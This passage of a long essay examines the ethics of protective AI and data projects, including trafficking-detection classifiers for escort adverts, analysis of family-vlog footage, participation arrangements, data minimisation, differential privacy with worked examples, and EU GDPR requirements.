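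"Always" goes too far. A minimum wage protects workers by binding their employer, and a worker who can count on it depends less on her boss's goodwill. People also have ordinary reasons to call on the state. A woman who calls the police about a violent husband may simply want him out of the house. *States of Freedom* (2022), an article on Brown's book in the journal *Polity*, suggests that groups who call on the state want more than to hold on to their pain and reproach the powerful.

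Neither Young's argument nor Brown's is much use for people who cannot decide for themselves. A four-year-old in a family vlog depends on someone else's decisions, whether a regulator's or her parents'. People in immediate danger may also need help before anyone can ask what they want. A doctor treats an unconscious patient without permission, but has to ask once the patient wakes up. The same limit makes sense for other protectors, who may make only the decisions a person cannot make herself, and only while she cannot make them.

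### How software reads escort adverts

Anti-trafficking software is often used on behalf of adults who could speak for themselves. Human trafficking is the exploitation of people, often for sex or labour, through force, deception or abuse of power. Some traffickers advertise their victims online, so researchers have built classifiers that search escort adverts for signs of trafficking. Other tools analyse photographs and location tags, or link related adverts into networks to show police and charities where trafficking may be concentrated.

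A text classifier typically works in three steps:

1. People label a set of adverts as suspicious or not, using past cases or their own judgment.
2. The software learns which words and patterns are more common in the suspicious adverts.
3. It scores new adverts, and somebody, often the police, looks into those with high scores.

*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) describes the features that such work treats as risk factors, including ethnic terms such as "black" and "asian", services such as BDSM, words such as "queer" and "trans", and poor English, which supposedly shows that the person is foreign. Some researchers also assume that pimps write the adverts, although many people may write their own.

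None of these features shows that anyone used force. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 adverts involve trafficking, and that poor English appears in 30% of those and in 10% of the rest. It would then appear in 60 trafficking adverts and 980 others. Although poor English would be three times as common in trafficking adverts, about 94% of the adverts that contain it would not involve trafficking.

Combining features helps only if each adds new information. Suppose that an ethnic term also appears in 30% of the trafficking adverts and 10% of the rest. If it were unrelated to the quality of the English within each group, both features would appear in 18 trafficking adverts and 98 others, so about 16% of the matches would be correct. But a migrant who writes in her second language may also be more likely to mention her ethnicity. If the two features always appeared together, the share of correct matches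 would stay at 6%. A classifier that counted them as separate evidence would raise her score twice for being a migrant.

The labels used to train the software can add to the problem. Nair and colleagues report that Canadian authorities use trafficking laws disproportionately against migrant sex workers. If a developer uses police cases as examples of trafficking, the software may learn to flag the people police already suspect.

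A false flag can lead to police surveillance of someone who sells sex by choice. Nair and colleagues also describe a "chilling effect", in which sex workers who fear prosecution censor their adverts and lose income. This can affect people the software never flags. Even when a flag is correct, help may be unwelcome, because some trafficking survivors do not want to be rescued or to press charges, and some fear the criminal justice system more than their traffickers.

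The protection paradox applies here when rescuers take over the trafficker's control of a person's life. If police detain a woman and decide where she will live and whether she will testify, she has again lost the power to make those decisions. An independent sex worker was already making her own decisions, so for her the software creates a problem she did not have before.

### The case for searching anyway

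A person under a trafficker's control may have no phone of her own and no chance to speak to a stranger alone, so an advert may be the only trace of her that outsiders can see. If police wait for victims to come forward, they will mostly hear from those who still have some freedom. The worry about consenting adults also does not apply to children, since a 15-year-old advertised for sex needs help no matter who wrote the advert.

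Consulting survivors does not fully answer this argument. Survivors know far more about trafficking than most software developers do, but they have already escaped, and people who are still trapped may face different obstacles or want different things.

Judging a detection system requires knowing how many victims it helped find whom the police would otherwise have missed, how those people fared afterwards, and how many sex workers the police investigated for each victim they found. Nair and colleagues give none of these figures. They offer good reasons to expect harm, but do not show that it outweighs the benefit to the victims such systems find.

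Searching adverts for a particular missing girl is easier to defend than searching them for people who are Asian or transgender, because neither trait is evidence that anyone is in danger. If parents report their daughter missing, software can compare her photograph with the pictures in adverts. The search still covers everybody's pictures, and face matching makes mistakes, but a match is evidence about that particular girl.

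### Five steps before building

Nair and colleagues, a team mostly from McGill University and the AI institute Mila in Montreal, originally planned to detect trafficking in online adverts. They changed their minds while developing "Radical Questioning", a method for deciding whether to build an AI system at all. It has five steps:

1. *Define the problem.* The team asked who had framed trafficking as a detection problem and who benefited from that. Its aim changed from detecting trafficking to supporting survivors.
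2. *Identify the people affected.* Police tend to want surveillance and arrests, while charities often want to identify victims. Sex workers' organisations want autonomy and less harm. Survivors can have mixed feelings about any intervention.
3. *Understand the context.* The team decided to judge success by whether survivors could pursue justice on their own terms, instead of by how many traffickers it caught.
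4. *Map the ethical concerns.* Developers ask who will answer for the tool's mistakes, and what fairness and privacy mean to the people affected. The law may allow them to use public adverts even if doing so harms those people.
5. *Keep asking for feedback.* The team set up an advisory board that included survivors, to oversee how the tool developed and worked. Developers have to be willing to stop the project if the harm outweighs the benefit.

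The board's feedback led the team to automate less and emphasize consent more. The planned detector became a tool to help survivors preserve evidence, such as threatening messages, in case they later decide to go to court.

A detector picks out a woman who has not asked for help, and the police decide what to do about her, whereas the evidence tool lets a survivor decide for herself whether to keep a record. But the tool does not replace the detector, because a woman whose trafficker controls her phone may be unable to use it. It also creates a risk, since a trafficker who found the records would learn that she was preparing a case.

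Nair and colleagues report no outcome measures, such as how many survivors used the tool or whether the evidence helped them in court. They also do not explain whether the board could have stopped the project against the developers' wishes. They acknowledge that the five steps do not produce a clear answer, and that a team unwilling to change its goals could go through them for show. Gaining the trust of survivor-led organisations took sustained effort, for which a project with a short deadline may not have time.

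### Who gains from a protective project

The fourth step includes a question about the developers' own motives. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues raise the same issue as "secondary monetization", in which researchers can gain grants and reputation from the family videos while the children bear the risks.

In *Interfacing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good (AI4SG) and Relational AI Ethics*, Arora and Sarkar found papers that mention AI for social good in their keywords or funding details but do nothing further with the idea. They take this as a sign that the term is useful for raising money.

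Technology companies have more ways to gain. Magalhães and Couldry (2021), in *Giving by Taking Away*, examined 18 social-good projects and programmes involving Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or IBM. All of them served as marketing, and some brought more direct benefits:

- *Data.* Facebook's donation button collected payment details and transaction histories, which its privacy policy allowed it to use for commercial purposes.
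- *Product use.* Amazon held a competition for socially useful apps that ran on Alexa, its voice assistant, so people had to use Alexa to benefit from them.
- *Patents.* IBM reported nine pending patents from its social-good work. Facebook applied for a patent on a tool that looks for signs of suicide risk in users' posts.

Google also supplied schools with free software. In 2020 New Mexico's attorney general accused it of using the software to collect young children's locations and search histories without their parents' consent, and of mining students' emails for advertising. Google called the claims "factually wrong".

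Magalhães and Couldry also criticise a Google report on applicants to its 2018 competition for AI projects with a social purpose. The report says it is hard for such projects to collect data from vulnerable people, who are often "highly sensitive to privacy". It advises caution about privacy but does not discuss what these people think about their own well-being, though their reluctance to share data could have been a reason to ask them.

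Magalhães and Couldry chose the 18 projects deliberately and relied mostly on public documents, so they cannot show how common such benefits are or how much money the companies made. Profit also does not prove that a project is harmful. Facebook employees wrote that the company had hired more people to review possible suicide posts so that it would miss fewer of them. The extra reviewers cost money and probably helped some users.

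The incentive to build is a bigger worry. If a grant pays for a detector, a team that decides against building one may have nothing to show. Nair and colleagues and the Dutch team each published a paper about a project they had changed or paused, so researchers can benefit from restraint as well. Funders could make restraint easier by funding the decision about whether to build separately from the development work.

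### Sharing data without sharing authority

Fairer terms for data do not necessarily give people more authority. In *Diversity and neocolonialism in Big Data research*, Helm, de Götzen and colleagues (2023) studied their own EU-funded project, which collected data to develop a social platform focused on diversity. Its pilot sites included India, Mexico, Mongolia and Paraguay, as well as Denmark, Italy and the United Kingdom. The researchers found workable ways to avoid taking data from poorer countries solely to benefit richer ones, but found it "infinitely more difficult" to escape paternalism, in which the richer partners assume they know what the others need.

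Extraction was easier to fix, probably because partners can agree in writing on who may copy the data and who gets credit for the results. But a university could receive every record and full credit while still working on a question that someone in another country chose. To avoid that, the partners have to share authority before they settle the topic and budget, when there may be no money yet to pay anyone for taking part.

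It is hard to say how often projects involve the people they are supposed to help. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on agentic AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act over time to pursue goals. They recorded each paper's subject, the UN development goals it addressed, and the system's type, autonomy, purpose, extent of deployment, evaluation method and intended place of use, but not whether affected people helped define the problem or oversee the work. They recommend that future papers report this.

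The survey does contain some indirect evidence. Only 14 papers named a specific country, city, region or population, and researchers can't easily consult a community they haven't identified. Only 11 papers relied mainly on a user study and five on a field study. Even a user study may involve only the officials who operate a system, not the people it makes decisions about. However, Nemkova and colleagues coded the papers from their titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any involvement described only in the full text.

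### Four ways to divide the power

"Participation" can mean anything from attending one meeting to controlling the whole project. The differences become clear when people object or cannot speak for themselves.

| Arrangement | Power of the people affected | If they object | If they cannot speak for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | They give advice | The team can go ahead anyway | Others may advise for them, but nobody has to listen |
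| Shared control | They can change or stop the project | The project waits until both sides agree | An independent representative can use their vote |
| Community-run data work | They choose the question and control the data | Members settle it among themselves, or some leave | More powerful members may decide for them |
| Refusal to build | None, unless they made or requested the refusal | They go without the tool, or someone else builds it | They avoid its harms but also lose any help |

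Consultation can greatly improve a project if the developers are willing to listen, as the Montreal team was, but it offers little protection against developers who are not. An advisory board has real control only if the team agrees in advance that the board can stop the work and gives it enough time and information to decide.

When a community runs the work, its members set the goals instead of outsiders. Latin American activists who count feminicides, for example, could turn down software that would have automated their work. But running a database takes time and money, and some members of a community can have power over others. Parents who run family vlogs, for instance, would be a poor choice to control research on their children.

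Martinez Pandiani and colleagues hold that researchers should sometimes refuse to use an intrusive technology under any conditions. Refusing can be right, but a team that decides not to search for trafficking victims, without asking any survivors, is deciding for them just as much as a team that builds a detector. Refusal is less paternalistic when it comes from the people the system would watch. Even then, another developer can ignore the refusal unless a law or contract makes it binding.

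The people affected may also disagree. Some trafficking survivors may want police to search every advert, while sex workers may fear the same search, and both groups may be right about their own interests. A vote among survivors alone would leave out the people most likely to suffer from false flags. It can help to decide on each part of a project separately. An evidence tool that survivors can choose whether to use does not need every sex worker's approval. But nobody who advertises online can opt out of a search of all adverts, so sex workers should have a say in whether it happens and what it looks for.

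Young children need someone to represent them, but in the family vlog case both the parents and the researchers have conflicts of interest. A children's ombudsman or a court-appointed guardian would be more independent. Adults who grew up in family vlogs could explain what it was like, although those who come forward may have had unusually bad experiences. Older children can answer some questions themselves. An eight-year-old can say which scenes she hates having online, even if she doesn't understand a data protection policy.

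When a child is too young to answer, her representative can favour the option that leaves her the most choice later. An anonymous total of screen time reveals little that she might want to take back at 16. A file of guesses about her emotions is harder to take back, because others may have copies by the time she is old enough to object.

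## What a project team can change

A project team decides what data to analyse, which labels to use, where the software runs and what to publish, though it usually can't change the law, the platform or the family. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues built a protocol around these decisions. It divides a project into four stages and identifies 16 points where a technical choice can make people easier to harm.

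| Stage | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Dataset design | How many people to include; how to select them; whether to treat them as comparable; how detailed the data should be; what justifies using it |
| Operationalisation (turning a question into something software can measure) | Whether to analyse whole scenes or individuals; whether labels are binary, a list or a scale; which categories to use |
| Inference and evaluation | Where the software runs; which model to use; how much its answers may vary between runs; how confident it must be; how to measure its mistakes |
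| Dissemination | How to tell the story; whether to show pictures; what to publish |

At each point, the team asks four questions. Does this choice increase exposure? Does it lock people into a narrative that others wrote? Who gains money, credit or reputation from it, and who bears the risk? Does it push people to behave in ways that suit the software?

The protocol also suggests, for example, that a team using a language model to interpret scenes run it several times and report how much the answers vary. The Dutch team planned to avoid this variation by using only models that always give the same answer for the same picture. That makes the results repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

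### One decision, step by step

The entry on how detailed the data should be shows how the protocol works:

1. *Technical question.* Should the software analyse thumbnails or individual frames?
2. *Tension.* More detail gives more precise evidence, but also means more judgments about each child.
3. *Questions for the team.* What is the least detail that would make the claim credible? Would more detail change the claim, or only make it more precise? Do different measures need different levels?
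4. *Response.* Start with the least intrusive level, justify each increase separately for each measure, and write down what every level gains and loses.

The question about changing the claim is the most useful one. Thumbnails can't show how long a child is on screen, so moving from thumbnails to frames changes what the team can claim. Moving from a sample of frames to every frame only narrows the margin of error, and a hand-checked sample was already precise enough. A team that took the question seriously would have stopped at the sample. The suggestion to sample over time appears in the protocol under the decision about how many people to include, so a team that fills in the entries one by one could miss it.

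The same question has a different answer for partial nudity. If the worry is that channels use half-dressed children to attract viewers, thumbnails are the better evidence, because channels advertise with them. A person could check a year of thumbnails without searching any footage of bath time.

### What the protocol leaves out

The 16 decisions begin with dataset design, when a team has usually already decided to build something. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues ask beforehand whether researchers should use intrusive technology at all, but that question has no entry of its own, and no entry covers who funds the work or who can stop it. A team can therefore say who gains at all 16 points and still have no obvious place to change who gains.

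The protocol is also slow. Asking four questions about each of 16 decisions, for each of the journalist's three measures, would require 192 answers. The researchers acknowledge that they had ethics officers, review boards and time to think, which a small charity may not have. Such a charity could reasonably start with three decisions: how detailed the data should be, which categories to use and what to publish.

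Martinez Pandiani and colleagues also admit that their protocol comes from a single case under European law and that they do not assess how accurate any model is. They warn of "ethics washing", which means citing an ethics section or checklist to look responsible without dealing with the problem. Their protocol carries this risk because it is a table, which a busy team can fill in without changing anything. In an account of their fellowship, Helm and Martinez Pandiani (2025) had already insisted that research ethics "is not a checklist". They planned to turn the work into a shareable toolkit and hoped to hold a workshop.

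No independent test or detailed criticism of the protocol seems to have appeared since June 2026, so nobody knows whether it changes what teams do. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving the same brief to twenty teams, half of them with the protocol, and comparing how much personal data each design would collect and keep.

An outside audit is one answer to ethics washing. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) observe that many "AI for good" projects are never evaluated for their actual effects, and propose a method for doing so. Auditors interview the project team about who governs the project, how it is expected to do good, what model and data it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has had. They then rate the answers in a form the public can debate. One criterion behind the method is that a project must argue publicly why AI serves its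 purpose better than the alternatives. That argument would have been hard to make for the Dutch detector.

Züger and colleagues designed the audit for systems already in use, so it comes too late to protect the first people in a dataset. It also relies heavily on interviews with people who have an interest in looking good. But a team that expects an auditor has a reason to keep honest notes, and the auditor could check the protocol's written justifications.

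### Keeping less data

Some safeguards reduce what the system captures, keeps or reveals, and they don't depend on how carefully a team reflects. Each addresses only part of the problem.

| Safeguard, in the order a team meets it | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or coarser pictures | The number of judgments, and the amount that can leak | The choice of question and labels |
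| Body outlines instead of faces | Recognition by strangers | Recognition by people who know the household |
| Labels for visible behaviour | Guesses about feelings or character | The record that a particular scene exists |
| Processing on local computers | Copies held by outside companies | Everything the team itself can see |
| Human review of uncertain cases | Wrong labels | Exposure, which it increases |
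| Early deletion | Leaks and later reuse | Anything already published or copied |
| Publishing only totals | Attention to individuals | Identification when the groups are small |

These changes have little effect on monetisation, since a team can delete every frame and still collect its grant. They also do little about algorithmic optimisation, since families have just as much reason to coach a smile when the score is computed on a local server. Not attaching money or penalties to the score does help with algorithmic optimisation.

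Human review can reduce one harm while adding to another. The protocol recommends that a person look at detections close to the confidence threshold. A similar check appears to have reduced unequal treatment in child welfare. The Daily Record's *Protecting the vulnerable, or automating harm?* cites a 2022 study of a risk score for families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Used alone, the score would have flagged Black children for investigation 20% more often than white children. With social workers involved in the decisions, the gap fell to 9%. Reviewing possible nudity in a family video may also prevent a false accusation, but the reviewer has to look at the child. The review would also miss mistakes the model made with high confidence.

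The article's author, a social worker who researches family violence, is helping to develop iCare, a surveillance camera meant to detect physical violence. Its software analyses how people's limbs move and ignores their faces and voices. Limiting the data this way makes sense in a nursing home, where staff may want to know that somebody hit a resident but don't need a recording of every conversation.

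The camera still has to capture everybody in the room for the system to track how their limbs move. Even moving stick figures reveal when a resident gets up, undresses or has a visitor, and their absence reveals when the room is empty. In a room with one bed, people can tell whose movements they are without seeing a face. An alert also creates a new record that violence may have happened at a certain place and time.

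Reducing data at capture is safer than reducing it during analysis. The depth sensors that monitored hand-washing in the hospital case never captured an identifiable face. If a camera records ordinary video and the software ignores the faces, they are still in the recording, and a later update could start to analyse them. A buyer should therefore ask what the device stores and for how long, as well as what it analyses.

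Leaving information out can also cause mistakes. Two brothers wrestling on a carpet and a man attacking his son may move in similar ways, and their faces and voices would help tell the scenes apart. But more data doesn't guarantee a better answer. The same article reports that classroom systems with cameras and microphones often mistake laughing, coughing and roughhousing for aggression. A team can only find out which design makes fewer mistakes by testing both, preferably with actors.

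Early deletion is easy for anyone to understand, but the law may not require it. The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, accepts in draft guidelines on scientific research that researchers may sometimes keep personal data for later projects that grow out of their first results. This makes sense for a long-running medical study whose patients agreed to it. It would be a poor reason to keep footage of a four-year-old in the bath, and a team that promised to delete its footage should not use the permission to break that promise.

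### Adding noise to a count

Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a women's refuge reports that it helped 212 women this year, and a violent husband knows about 211 of them. He can deduce from the total that there is one more. Differential privacy prevents this deduction by adding random noise to the result before publication.

Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two versions of a dataset, *X* and *X*′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*:

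P(*A*(*X*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*X*′) ∈ *E*) + δ

Whatever the refuge publishes must be almost as likely with the wife's record as without it. The privacy parameter ε ("epsilon") sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ ("delta"), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. It can be zero for a simple count.

For a count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the largest change that one person can make to the result, divided by ε. One woman can change the refuge's count by 1. If the refuge chooses ε = 0.5:

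scale = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

The noise will be between -6 and 6 about 95% of the time, so the refuge might publish 209 or 215 instead of 212. That hardly matters to a government deciding how much money refuges need. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, any published figure is at most 1.65 times as likely with the wife's record as without it. If her husband thought there was a 50% chance that she went to the refuge, he can't be more than about 62% sure after seeing the figure, however much he knows about the other women.

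The protection weakens with each count published. If the refuge published ten such counts and all of them included the same woman, the ten values of ε would add up to 5, and the limit on the husband's certainty would rise from 62% to about 99%. An organisation therefore has to set a total for ε in advance and stop publishing counts when it reaches that total, even if another would be useful.

Noise also does more damage to figures for small groups. An error of 6 is trivial next to 212 but makes a true count of 3 meaningless. The study of Dutch family vlogs is an extreme case because it covered only four channels. Suppose the team published the average share of running time that shows a child and wanted to hide whether any particular family was in the study. One family could shift that average by as much as 25 percentage points, so at ε = 0.5 differential privacy would require noise with a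 scale of 50 points, which would make the result worthless. With 1,000 channels the scale would be 0.2 points, and a regulator could use the figure.

It suits large-scale statistics much better. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) applies it to figures on how people move during pandemics, natural disasters and outbreaks of violence. In these cases, agencies need to know how many people went somewhere but not who they were.

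Differential privacy limits only what a published result reveals. The refuge still holds the women's names, and a burglar or a corrupt employee can still read them. Adding noise to a count of "helpless victims" would not change that label or give the women any say in whether the refuge collects the data.

### Private data and individual aid

Differential privacy works badly for programmes that have to choose individuals, because it hides the differences between people that a programme like Togo's relies on to find the poor. Kohli and Blumenstock simulated a national version of that programme in which the phone company added noise to everyone's records before the government saw them. The aim was to find the poorest 29% of 4.95 million adults, or about 1.4 million people.

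One simulation tested standard differential privacy and *k*-anonymity, an older method that makes each record look the same as at least *k* − 1 others, on an aid programme. Accuracy fell by 4.7% to 9.7%. Nationally, 115,000 to 240,000 more poor people would have gone without aid, or 8% to 17% of the people the programme was meant to reach. In a second simulation, the same methods would have turned a profit into a loss for a company that makes small loans by phone in Nigeria.

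Kohli and Blumenstock therefore developed "targeted" differential privacy, which applies the guarantee only to people whose records are already similar. A parameter, *B*, sets how similar they must be. At *B* = 2, the maximum, the method is ordinary differential privacy. At *B* = 0.25, only about 2,000 more poor people in Togo would have missed out.

How good that trade-off is depends on the attack. The method gave up only 12.6% of the protection that ordinary differential privacy offers against "singling out", in which somebody isolates one person's record. Against an attacker who tries to tell likely values in a record from unlikely ones, its protection score was under 7%, compared with 83.5% for ordinary differential privacy. This weakness is hard to avoid because the information that separates poor people from richer ones also helps an attacker. Kohli and Blumenstock stress that the method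 supplements privacy laws and policies rather than replacing them.

Protecting privacy interferes much less with getting aid to poor people if applicants trust the agency with their real data. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) addresses the problem that receiving anti-poverty aid reveals that a person is poor, which can bring shame or jealousy. In the paper's model, the agency tells each applicant privately whether they will get aid. A guarantee called joint differential privacy ensures that changing one applicant's data barely affects what the others are told. The decision about that applicant can still depend fully on their own data, so the agency can help them if they are poor.

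The loss from this protection provably becomes negligible, relative to the size of the programme, as the programme grows. This is consistent with the losses in the Togo simulation because the two methods hide data from different people. Adding noise to phone records protects subscribers from the government as well as from outsiders, whereas the private decisions protect applicants from one another and let the agency see everything it needs. The private decisions don't help an applicant if her neighbours watch her queue for food, so a payment to her phone would protect her better than any formula.

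Jacobsen and Kohli also compare choosing individuals with choosing whole groups, such as districts. The strength of the privacy guarantee hardly affects which approach works better. Choosing groups tends to work better when the budget is small, data is expensive, most people are poor, differences between groups are large and individual need is hard to predict. Several of these conditions are common in emergencies. The results are mathematical and the paper reports no field trial, but they suggest that an agency should compare the two approaches before it asks for anyone's phone records.

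### What European law requires

A team in the European Union also has to satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, which are genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and information that reveals someone's ethnic origin, politics, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The rule also covers information that reveals these things indirectly, so a guess about a child's health from her face could fall under it.

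Small design choices can therefore change a project's legal position. Software that follows each sibling from video to video has to recognise their faces, which makes its data biometric. Software that only reports whether any child is present doesn't identify anybody, so its data probably isn't biometric, although the footage is still personal data.

Article 9 makes an exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards. The team may also have to write an impact assessment under Article 35, because European regulators treat the combination of sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology as high-risk. The assessment describes the planned work, its risks and the safeguards, and the team has to review it as the project changes. If the Dutch team added emotion labels halfway through, for example, an assessment that covered only screen time would no longer be enough.

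The law also requires processing to be fair. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues interpret this as a test that goes beyond standard duties such as transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. Each of the journalist's three requests runs into trouble at a different point:

1. *Is the aim legitimate?* Evidence about child labour and exploitation is a legitimate aim for all three.
2. *Is the technology necessary, and can it do the job?* Emotion software fails here, because it can't establish what a child feels from one frame.
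3. *Is there a less intrusive way?* The screen-time detector fails here, because people can check a sample by hand.
4. *Is there a fair balance between the interests?* Only the search for partial nudity gets this far. The guide it would create to those scenes is a high price for a more exact count.

A court might disagree on any of these. But the order is helpful because a team has to weigh a child's privacy against the public benefit only if the easier questions haven't already ruled the project out.

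These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal widened the definition of scientific research so far that companies developing AI could use exceptions meant for research in the public interest. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states dropped that definition.

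The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models and verifying identity, with safeguards. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, and in early October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described its political groups as still far apart. In mid-November, Netzpolitik's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still called the changes "planned". Teams starting now should follow the current GDPR, especially if they hope to rely on the research exception.

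The EDPB's draft guidelines may clarify that exception. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) explains that the draft covers commercial as well as academic research, including research with AI, but doesn't specifically address biometric or health data. A team that wants to store children's faces will therefore find little guidance on storing them.

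### Balancing without numbers

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues can reject a numerical trade-off and still support this legal test, since judges routinely balance free speech against privacy without scoring either. A single score is also hard to trust. If a team rated a child's lost privacy at 4 and the public benefit at 7, the result would depend on who chose the numbers.

A team can make many decisions without such a score. When it asks whether a method is necessary and whether a less intrusive one exists, it is comparing two ways of reaching the same goal, so it can prefer a hand-checked sample to a detector without deciding how much privacy is worth.

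The harder cases remain after a team has removed everything unnecessary. In the Togo simulation, moving from the targeted method to ordinary differential privacy would give everyone much better protection against some attacks, but about 113,000 more poor people would miss out on aid. Whoever runs the programme has to choose a value of *B*, and any value implies a view about how many people may go without money to keep the others' records private. If they refuse to discuss the number, the engineer who configures the system will make that choice.

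Balancing interests without numbers also makes ethics washing easier. A team can write that it "carefully weighed the interests involved" and go ahead with the project it wanted from the start. This is harder to do when the team reports a number such as a false-positive rate.

Before starting, a team can write down its estimates of the system's reach, errors and benefits, along with a result that would end the project, such as a pilot in which most of the flags are wrong. The ethics board, or whoever represents the children, can then see what the team expected and hold it to the stopping point it set. The estimates can inform the decision, but they don't measure how much a child's privacy matters, so somebody still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm.
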